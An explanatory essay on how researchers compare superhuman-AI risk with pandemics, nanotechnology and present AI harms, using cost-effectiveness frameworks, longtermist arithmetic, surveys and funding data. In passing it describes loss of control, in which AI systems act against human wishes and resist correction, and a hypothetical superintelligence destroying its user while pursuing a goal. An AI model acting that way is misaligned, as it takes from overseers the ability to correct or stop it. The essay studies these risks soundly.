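# Why some researchers focus on superhuman AI rather than other speculative dangers or present harms

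## What is the question, and whom does it concern?

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers both present harms and dangers that may arise later. Already, lending software turns down one ethnic group more often than another, fraudsters clone voices, and chatbots give unsafe medical advice. A minority of researchers concentrate on AI systems more capable than people at nearly everything, which do not yet exist, and on the years in which such systems might arrive. These researchers fear that humanity could lose control of the systems, or that a small group could use them to take power over everyone else. Some think human extinction could result.

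A sceptical newcomer may wonder why superhuman AI deserves more study than other disasters from science fiction, such as hostile aliens, runaway nanotechnology or a plague that escapes from a laboratory. The newcomer may find it even harder to see why anyone would spend a career on any of these while AI does damage today. Specialists have raised the same doubts. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of such objections, discusses the jibe that worrying about superhuman machines is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It quotes the reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas researchers already put huge resources into making AI more capable. A closer analogy would be a plan to settle Mars without considering what the settlers would breathe.

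That reply somewhat weakens the charge that the danger is imaginary. It doesn't settle whether AI deserves more attention than an engineered pandemic, since laboratories are also working hard on biotechnology, and it doesn't address present harms, such as those to people whose loan applications are rejected by software.

### Two comparisons and two kinds of answer

The newcomer's question combines two comparisons. The first is between superhuman AI and other speculative dangers. None of these has happened on the scale people fear, so the comparison must rely on argument, analogy and expert judgement. The second is between future AI and the harms of present AI. There is much more evidence of the present harms, which already have victims and are recorded in court files and audits.

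A person can answer the two questions differently. A biologist might put future catastrophes before present harms and still rank pandemics above AI. A civil-rights lawyer might consider superhuman AI a far more credible danger than runaway nanotechnology and still think both are less urgent than a wrongful arrest caused by face-recognition software.

Many experts also now expect the future dangers to arrive sooner. When Baum (2016) described the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, even the worried side allowed that superintelligent computers might be decades or centuries away. In September 2026 the head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that many experts now think AI could transform society within the next few years. If they are right, the choice between preventing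 present and future harms is partly a choice about when to protect the same people.

Each comparison allows two kinds of answer. A causal answer explains how people came to hold the priority, through what they read, whom they met and who paid them. A justifying answer gives reasons to think the priority is correct, such as the probability of a disaster, the number of lives at stake and the good that extra work would do.

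Public debate often mixes up the question of why people hold a view with the question of whether it is right. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru sees talk of an existential threat as a diversion created by people who invest heavily in AI companies. It also cites Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who was sceptical of speculative predictions and wanted full attention on current problems. A suspicious listener could say that Meta also had products to protect. If a commercial interest were enough to refute a view, it would refute both the investors' warnings and Clegg's scepticism.

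Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief because of where it came from. Suppose a researcher began to worry about superhuman AI after reading a novel at fifteen, and now draws a salary from a donor who shares the worry. Whether a very capable AI system would resist correction depends on how such systems work, not on the novel or the salary.

How a community came to hold a view affects how much weight its members' testimony deserves, but not whether their arguments are sound. If a community recruits believers and pays them to go on believing, its members would probably hold the view whether or not it was true. Their number is then poor evidence for it, and an outsider who cannot check the arguments should discount their testimony.

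The inference also fails in the other direction. A sound argument for working on superhuman AI would not show that people chose the work because of it, since they may have found the argument afterwards. It also would not explain why others heard the same argument and chose to work on malaria.

Swoboda and colleagues deal with the problem by setting aside who made each argument and rewriting it as premises and a conclusion. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are less consistent. They write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive, yet they promise in their introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics".

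### The basic terms

*Superhuman AI*, also called superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. For example, a single system might run a drug company's research, argue its patent cases and design its own successor, all better than the leading people in those fields. A program that beats every chess champion does not qualify, because it does only one thing.

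*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It need not be superhuman at everything. Software that did most office and laboratory work as well as an ordinary professional might be enough, if it was cheap and easy to copy. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites estimates that anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI engineer could run at once. The range is so wide that it supports little beyond the general point that many copies could run at once. The *AI transition* is the period in which the world moves from depending on human labour and decisions to depending largely on AI.

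An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, for example from a pathogen, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of worldwide disaster, including one that humanity would survive, such as a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people.

Swoboda and colleagues complain, with examples from both sides, that writers use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Showing that extinction is very unlikely does not show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. They reserve "existential" for extinction, which is what most of the public debate is about, but note that the philosopher Toby Ord also includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. Ord's wider sense fits the subject better because *loss of control*, a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop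 them, might be irreversible even if everyone survived.

*Present harms* are damage that deployed AI systems do now. A standard example is a credit-scoring model that rejects members of one group more often than equally reliable borrowers from another. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tracks such cases through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Human editors vet each entry and draw mostly on English-language media and prominent events, so the count depends on reporting as well as harm. It surely misses a great deal, such as biased lending models that never make the news but may wrong thousands of people.

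Some dangers fall between these categories. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues took an AI system designed to find medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons instead. Nobody was hurt, and no superhuman AI was involved. Much of the work on catastrophic AI risk concerns such misuse, so any head count for that field overstates the number of people who study superhuman AI.

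### How many people work on each

Qureshi gives 80,000 Hours' own estimate that "only a few thousand" people were focused on the most important challenges from AI as of February 2026. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident from his familiarity with the organisations involved that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). A count of staff at dedicated AI safety organisations, based on team pages and professional profiles, gives a lower figure of roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. This count leaves out academics and company engineers who work on the subject part-time. The estimates agree on the order of magnitude but should not be relied on for more precision.

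The best evidence on ethics and fairness work comes from conferences. The programme chairs of the main one, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, report in FAccT (2026) a record 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before. They accepted 325 and needed 640 reviewers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) uses a broader category, responsible AI, and reports that leading AI conferences accepted 1,278 such papers in 2024, up from 992 in 2023. The category includes security and safety as well as fairness and privacy, so not all of these papers are about ethics.

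*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the only study that measures both fields with the same method. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the matches. They kept 6,442 papers and labelled each paper and author by the kind of terms that appeared.

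| | Safety terms only | Ethics terms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

At those conferences, 2.8 percent of papers deal only with safety and 2.9 percent only with ethics. The safety papers include work on ordinary failures, such as a model that breaks down when its surroundings differ from its training data, so the share that deals with superhuman AI must be smaller still. Published papers also understate the size of AI development. In the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI credits industry with over 90 percent of notable AI models, and companies publish only part of their staff's work. The people who focus on superhuman AI are therefore "a subset" both of AI researchers and of those who study AI's dangers.

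The two camps overlap. The bottom row of the table shows that 51 percent of authors with more than one paper have published on both sides. This measure is generous, since a single matching term from the other list is enough to count an author as having done so, and Roytburg and Miller also found that 83 percent of collaborations stay within one camp. Still, much of the technical work serves both concerns. Baum gives the example of preventing unwanted side effects, where a machine does harm while pursuing some other goal. Engineers want a military drone that does not kill civilians, and they would want a superintelligent stock trader that does not attack people.

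### How much money goes to each

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, more than it had spent on all global catastrophic risks, including pandemics, by February 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy. That earlier total was about $828 million (in 2022 dollars), according to the forum post *Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?*.

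The online grant platform Manifund lists funding by funder in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. The entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The July 2026 edition said that the large donors, apart from the new OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. Little of the growth up to then came from newly persuaded donors.

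No similar list seems to exist for ethics and fairness work, presumably because university salaries and general research grants pay for much of it. Any claim that one field has more funding than the other is therefore based on evidence about only one of them.

The comparison with AI development depends much less on exact figures. US private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the latest Stanford figures, according to Particle.news in *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Finds Adoption Surging* (2026). That is roughly 500 times the philanthropic total for AI safety in 2025. The first sum is investment in a single country and the second is donations from several, but even if the true safety figure were ten times higher, it would be only 2 percent of the investment. Advocates of the focus on superhuman AI often cite how little is spent on safety as a sign of neglectedness, the idea being that extra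 work achieves most where few people are doing it. But neglect alone doesn't show that a problem deserves more work.

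## How can dangers that have never happened be compared?

Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find by evidence and argument where money and work do the most good, compare problems using a formula with three terms: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness, and tractability (how far extra work would help). Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, first drew up these criteria to choose its own causes, and 80,000 Hours later developed a numerical version.

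People can apply the formula to disasters that have never happened because it doesn't need a record of past cases. It relies instead on estimates, some of them little better than guesses, and is mainly useful for showing which guess the ranking depends on.

### Three ratios

A donor would like to know how much good one extra dollar would do, and someone choosing a career can ask the same about one extra year of work. Few people could estimate either directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the quantity into three ratios:

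- Importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

Multiplying them gives:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

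The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel.

Neglected problems score well because a dollar is a larger share of a small budget than of a big one. This assumes that people take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of the budget solves about as much as the doubling before it. But neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for it. Few institutes try to prevent ageing, partly because many scientists think it is too hard.

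Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, uses the three terms to rank pandemics above climate change. He thinks a pandemic that kills over 100 million people is about as likely in the next century as a large nuclear war or more than 6°C of warming. Climate finance is about $1.6 trillion, while spending against the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion. With probabilities that close, the gap in spending would be enough to put pandemics ahead of climate change, though Todd also thinks an engineered pandemic could kill more people than either nuclear war or warming.

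Anyone who applies the formula has to decide what counts as one problem, and that choice can distort the ranking. Malaria, for example, will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of global health. How the problem is defined can also affect how neglected AI looks. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. But every AI company also pays engineers to make its products do what customers want, and some of that work may help to keep more capable systems under control. The framework leaves this indirect effort out of neglectedness and lowers the tractability score instead, since the companies will already have tried many of the promising ideas.

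### A worked example

Suppose, to use invented figures, that some danger has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here the expected number of deaths is 1% of 8 billion plus 99% of zero, or 80 million. This figure is an average over many imagined worlds, not a prediction, since in each world either everyone dies or no one does.

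Suppose also that the world already spends $1 billion on reducing the danger, and that another $10 million would cut the risk by one part in ten thousand.

| Ratio | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Importance | 800,000 expected deaths averted per 1% of the problem solved |
| Tractability | 0.01% of the problem solved per 1% more money |
| Neglectedness | 1% more money per $10 million |

The product is 8,000 expected deaths averted for $10 million, or $1,250 each.

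If the danger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening instead of 1 in 100, it accounts for only 80,000 expected deaths. The same work then averts eight of them, at $1.25 million each. The cost per death averted is also $1.25 million if the chance is 1 in 100 but the work is a thousand times less effective than hoped. Overestimating the work's effectiveness therefore weakens the case as much as overestimating the danger's probability by the same factor, though public argument is mostly about the danger.

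The charity evaluator GiveWell provides a benchmark. Its *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life through the programmes it recommends at $3,500 to $5,500. In August 2026 GiveWell announced its largest grant so far, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that the nets will prevent about 67,000 deaths, which works out at roughly $4,100 per death prevented.

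At $1,250 per death prevented, the hypothetical work is about three times as cost-effective as the nets, a small margin for such a speculative estimate. If $10 million cut the risk by one part in 40,000 instead of one in 10,000, the cost would rise to $5,000 per death prevented, and the nets would be more cost-effective. If the work were a thousand times less effective than assumed, the nets would be about 300 times as cost-effective.

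The evidence for the nets also differs in kind from the evidence for AI safety research. GiveWell started from a systematic review of studies in several countries. It then compared child deaths in neighbouring households on either side of provincial borders in the DRC, where only one side had recently received nets, and hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. No similar comparison is possible for AI safety research, because there is no second world without it to compare with ours.

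80,000 Hours concedes that tractability is usually the hardest term to score, because scoring it means predicting the future rather than measuring something that exists. In its scoring table, the share of a problem that doubling the effort would solve ranges from 100% to 0.01%, a ten-thousandfold difference. When a solution needs new techniques, the score comes from somebody's judgement. The ranking of the invented danger against malaria therefore depends on tractability, the term people know least about.

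A large funder doesn't have to commit all its money to one answer. Coefficient Giving is paying $212 million of the cost of the nets. It has also raised its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, about as much as it expects to commit to AI safety this year.

### Does the case depend on future generations?

The worked example counted only people alive today. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. It affects how importance is judged in the formula. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if only the present generation counts, but vastly worse if the people who would have lived later count too.

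In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) say they think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴ (a one followed by 24 zeros). Because they expect many readers to reject that figure, they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. For the smallest figure, they assume that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives per century and no conscious machines.

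For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. They also assume that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes, which would lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. They make similar estimates for strengthening health systems against pandemics and for searching for the remaining large asteroids, and they assume that saving a life with bed nets costs $4,000.

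| Lives gained per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (present lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI ranks first in every column, and on the smallest estimate it is the only one of the three dangers that does better than the nets. But Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI estimate, whereas the asteroid estimate draws on a telescope survey with a known budget. This difference raises the suspicion that estimates tend to be higher when nobody can check them.

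On their own cautious figures, Greaves and MacAskill get this result only by counting future people. Reducing the risk of death for 8 billion people by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 of them in expectation. If that costs $1 billion, it comes to $12,500 per life, about three times the cost of saving a life with nets. But the 0.1% risk was meant as a lower bound. Toby Ord put the risk at 10% in *The Precipice* (2020). If the same spending reduces that risk by the same proportion, the cost falls to $125 per life, far below the cost with nets.

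Spending has also changed. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on these issues, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. Manifund's list suggests that philanthropists may give nearly $2 billion in 2026. With diminishing returns, the next billion should achieve less than the billion whose effect Greaves and MacAskill estimated, unless researchers have found better uses for it.

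Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, try to justify preventing catastrophes without appealing to future generations, using the cost-benefit analysis that the US government already applies to road safety and pollution. They object that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the absence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, then almost any sacrifice by the present generation is worth a minuscule reduction in the risk, and no democracy would vote for such sacrifices.

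One calculation combines Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The result is about a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The calculation treats every existential catastrophe from AI as a mass killing, although Ord's definition also covers outcomes in which most people survive under permanent domination.

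Shulman and Thornley then estimate that a package of measures against all three dangers would cost under $400 billion over a decade, and suppose it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. This would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value a life by what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and the Department of Transportation's lowest figure was $7 million. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after a steep discount for the ten-year delay. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost.

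This is a good argument for more government spending on preventing catastrophes if the estimate of 0.1 percentage points is right. Shulman and Thornley defend that estimate by asking the reader to imagine 1,000 versions of the world and to agree that the package would prevent a disaster in at least one of them, though they would guess five.

The argument is much weaker for a donor who could buy malaria nets instead. Worldwide, cutting a risk to 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives for $400 billion, or $80,000 each. Even on the more hopeful guess, each life costs $16,000. The package passes the government's test because the government's benchmark for spending to save a life is well over a thousand times GiveWell's. The calculation also doesn't favour AI over the other dangers. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion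 is for biosecurity and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

Concern for future generations makes more difference when a person chooses among catastrophes. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, thought that every danger he knew of, with the possible exception of advanced AI, was far likelier to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. A longtermist has a strong reason to prefer work on a danger that might kill everyone, which favours work on AI, while a donor who cares only about people alive today has little reason to prefer it. Beckstead did not conclude that the other dangers matter much less for the long-term future, because he doubted that civilisation would be sure to recover after losing hundreds of millions of people.

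### Are the stakes really astronomical?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, and in a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, accepts the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument and disputes their arithmetic. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, supposes that every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving one more century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

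*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks as they were. The chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*, and getting through it secures this century and everything expected afterwards, worth *v*/*r* in total. The effort is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on the level of risk. A high risk makes action more urgent, but it also means that whoever survives this century will probably not last long. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth no more than halving a risk of 2%, and removing this century's risk entirely gains one century.

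More generous assumptions about the future's value make reducing risk more valuable, but they add least for people who think the danger is great. *High risk, low reward* also considers a future in which each century's value grows with the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 49,950 times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.2%, but 4.5 times as much if it is 20%.

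Thorstad shows how much a cost estimate can depend on assumptions about other risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1%, and one of their models gave a cost of $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. They had left out all other extinction risks. Adding a total extinction risk of 20% per century raises the cost to between $12,500 and $625,000. If the programme also affects only the present century, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million, compared with about $100 for malaria nets.

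Longtermists can avoid this problem by supposing that the present is a "time of perils", in which risk is high but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives the next few centuries. Survival would then secure an enormous future. Anyone who thinks of superhuman AI as a single test, after which humanity will be safe, makes a similar assumption. Thorstad considers it poorly supported. A longtermist could answer that even a 1% chance of a long, safe future restores very large expected values. That is true, but the argument then depends mostly on multiplying a small probability by an immense number.

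### If tiny chances are enough, why not worry about everything?

Philosophers call this difficulty *Pascal's mugging*, a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In a version Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward tomorrow. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

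Speculative disasters raise the same problem as Pascal's mugging. If hostile aliens have a one-in-a-trillion chance of exterminating humanity, and 10²⁴ future people are at stake, the result is a trillion expected deaths, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. The same calculation works for runaway nanotechnology and any other disaster that nobody can strictly rule out. So if a tiny chance of vast harm is enough to justify a priority, all of these dangers qualify, and the method gives no reason to choose superhuman AI over the rest. It doesn't even settle what to do about a single danger, since a radio message might placate the aliens or attract them, and an astronomical number of lives is at stake either way.

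Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They offer two replies, one of which is that the alternatives also have unappealing consequences. Their example is a chain of gambles that starts with a certain benefit, where each gamble has a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a far bigger prize. A person who refuses the last gamble must at some step turn down a far bigger prize because of a tiny drop in the odds.

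Greaves and MacAskill's other reply, that the probabilities in question may not be tiny, is more useful for ranking dangers. They estimate that $1 billion spent on AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. Cycling 35 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet against that risk. The chance that one person's contribution makes the difference is much smaller. They give the example of a donor who adds $10,000 to a $10 billion effort that cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000. On those figures, the donor changes the probability of catastrophe by one in 100 billion. They put it at one in ten billion, apparently by mistake, and even at that higher figure they expect to find few everyday decisions that depend on so small a chance.

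The chance of a disaster needs to be considered separately from the chance that a given piece of work prevents it. A danger can be quite likely even though any one person has only a minute chance of preventing it. A single vote or soldier is also very unlikely to decide the outcome, yet few people conclude that elections and wars are unimportant. Still, a researcher choosing a career may reasonably care about the chance that their own work would prevent the disaster.

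In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) responds to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The title refers to a rule of safety engineering that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who would dismiss a possible disaster, because wrongly dismissing it does far more harm than wrongly worrying about it.

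His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

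For AI that threatens the whole species, Price wants a stricter standard than the shuttle's and looks to commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. He proposes this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. It is crude because the aviation figure is a risk per flight, and nobody has said what would count as one flight of a superhuman AI system.

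Price concedes that his rule could forbid almost anything if people may claim any catastrophe they like, and says that in practice society has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. He argues that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant here because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

If that is right, it rebuts the charge that worry about AI depends on multiplying a negligible chance by an immense harm. But it isn't a reason to put AI first. The rule is for deciding which dangers to take seriously, so other dangers need to be tested too, and it doesn't rank those that pass.

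### How likely do people think these disasters are?

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are the best known from a single author. The table takes them from two papers, one by Shulman and Thornley and one by Greaves and MacAskill, and includes other estimates from the same papers. All are for roughly the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord (2020) | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% chance of existential catastrophe | More than 10% before 2070 (Carlsmith, 2021) |
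| Engineered pandemics | 3% chance of existential catastrophe | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50 for a pandemic, natural or engineered, that causes extinction (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe, 5% chance of a full-scale war | 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070 (Metaculus forecasters, 2025) |
| Asteroids over 10 km wide | 1 in 150 million chance of a collision | 1 in 15 billion for extinction, if 1% of such collisions would cause it |

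On these figures, Price's threshold of one in 10 million excludes a large asteroid, while AI, pandemics and nuclear war are all far above it. Price is therefore right that the claimed probabilities for AI are not tiny, but this is also true of pandemics and nuclear war.

Surveys and tournaments are better evidence than the estimates of a single author, whose views may be unusual. In 2008, a survey was taken at a conference on global catastrophic risks, whose participants were among the people most worried about such dangers at the time. Their median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 5% through superintelligent AI, 5% through weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, and 2% through an engineered pandemic. Nanotechnology weapons now get far less attention than AI, even though the two estimates were the same.

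The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported in 2023, is a harder test because it included sceptics. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, debated before giving their final probabilities of human extinction by 2100. The median specialist in each field gave 3% for AI, 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, 0.01% and 0.074% for the same three dangers. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates.

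Both groups ranked AI first. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, about 1 in 260, is tens of thousands of times higher than the aviation standard. This is good support for Price because the superforecasters have no special attachment to the subject. But the experts' estimate is eight times as high as the superforecasters' for AI and a hundred times as high for engineered pathogens. The three-part formula can therefore give very different costs per life saved, depending on which group's estimates are used.

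AI researchers are on the more worried side in surveys. The median respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and the median was again 5%. These researchers mostly build AI for a living, so there is much less reason to worry than with the 2008 conference that the sample attracted people who already feared catastrophe.

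However, their answers are not very stable. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment specifically through a failure to control AI systems, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Shulman and Thornley mention an earlier survey in which small changes in wording also changed the answers by an implausible amount. A researcher who says 5% probably means something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Such an answer is evidence against one in 10 million, but it is little help in deciding whether the right figure is 2% or 10%.

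Experience won't settle the matter soon either. Rain forecasters can check hundreds of predictions against the weather, but nobody would be left to check a prediction of extinction that came true. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, that would barely favour a person who gave AI a 0.38% chance of ending humanity by then over a person who gave it 10%, because the first would have put the chance of survival at about 99.6% and the second at 90%.

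Parts of some older estimates are also out of date. Ord reached his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Someone who is now almost certain that such AI will arrive within years, but keeps the 20%, would get nearly 20% overall. The 20% may also need revising, because Ord chose it before anyone had built systems like today's.

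The difference in probability may not matter much to someone deciding whether to work on AI or engineered pandemics. Ord and the tournament's experts both estimate that an existential catastrophe from AI is about three times as likely as one from an engineered pandemic. The range of plausible estimates of tractability is thousands of times wider than that. A biologist who can run a network that detects new pathogens in wastewater may well do more good that way than by retraining to work on AI, even if an AI catastrophe is more likely.

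## How did AI come to be picked over nanotechnology, asteroids and the rest?

Two influential organisations, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and 80,000 Hours, made AI a top priority in 2016, six years before the forecasting tournament. Both had looked at other problems first and published enough of their reasoning for outsiders to follow it.

### Nanotechnology ranked first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an influential early ranking. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed ways in which intelligent life on Earth might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of how probable he thought them:

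1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. something unforeseen
8. a disaster caused by a physics experiment
9. a natural disease
10. an asteroid or comet
11. runaway global warming

Bostrom meant his ranking to start a discussion, and he did not give each entry a probability. He feared nanotechnology most because a mature form might produce bacteria-sized robots that eat living matter and copy themselves. He thought such robots would be easier to build than to defend against, and hard to ban because their makers would need neither rare isotopes nor large factories. He gave superintelligence one short paragraph, in which a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem might turn the whole solar system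 into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

Hostile aliens appeared on a separate list of slower disasters. Bostrom thought an encounter was very unlikely any time soon and was content to leave the problem to future generations, because nobody can do anything about it now.

By 2008 AI had caught up with nanotechnology as a perceived extinction risk. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports that the median respondent at a conference gave nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI each a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Nanotechnology was still rated more likely to cause smaller disasters. The median respondent gave nanotechnology weapons a 25% chance of killing at least a million people and a 10% chance of killing at least a billion, compared with 10% and 5% for AI. The AI figure for a billion deaths is the same as the figure for extinction,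 which suggests that many respondents expected an AI disaster on that scale to leave no survivors.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. For example, they had excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Counting those blanks as zeros could only have lowered the medians. Still, anyone using these two sources alone to choose a danger to work on would have had at least as much reason to choose nanotechnology as AI.

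### What Open Philanthropy compared

Open Philanthropy, which began as a project of GiveWell, published its first overview of the subject, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in 2014. The overview describes the investigation behind it as "rather cursory". The investigation consisted mainly of conversations with Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom ran, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Open Philanthropy knew of no reliable estimate of the total risk.

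In June 2014, Alexander Berger published a fuller comparison, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, which began by separating natural dangers from those that people create. Our species is several hundred thousand years old. If it had faced a 10% chance of extinction in every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 30 such periods would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The natural risk was therefore probably lower than 10% per 10,000 years, which is only about 0.1% per century.

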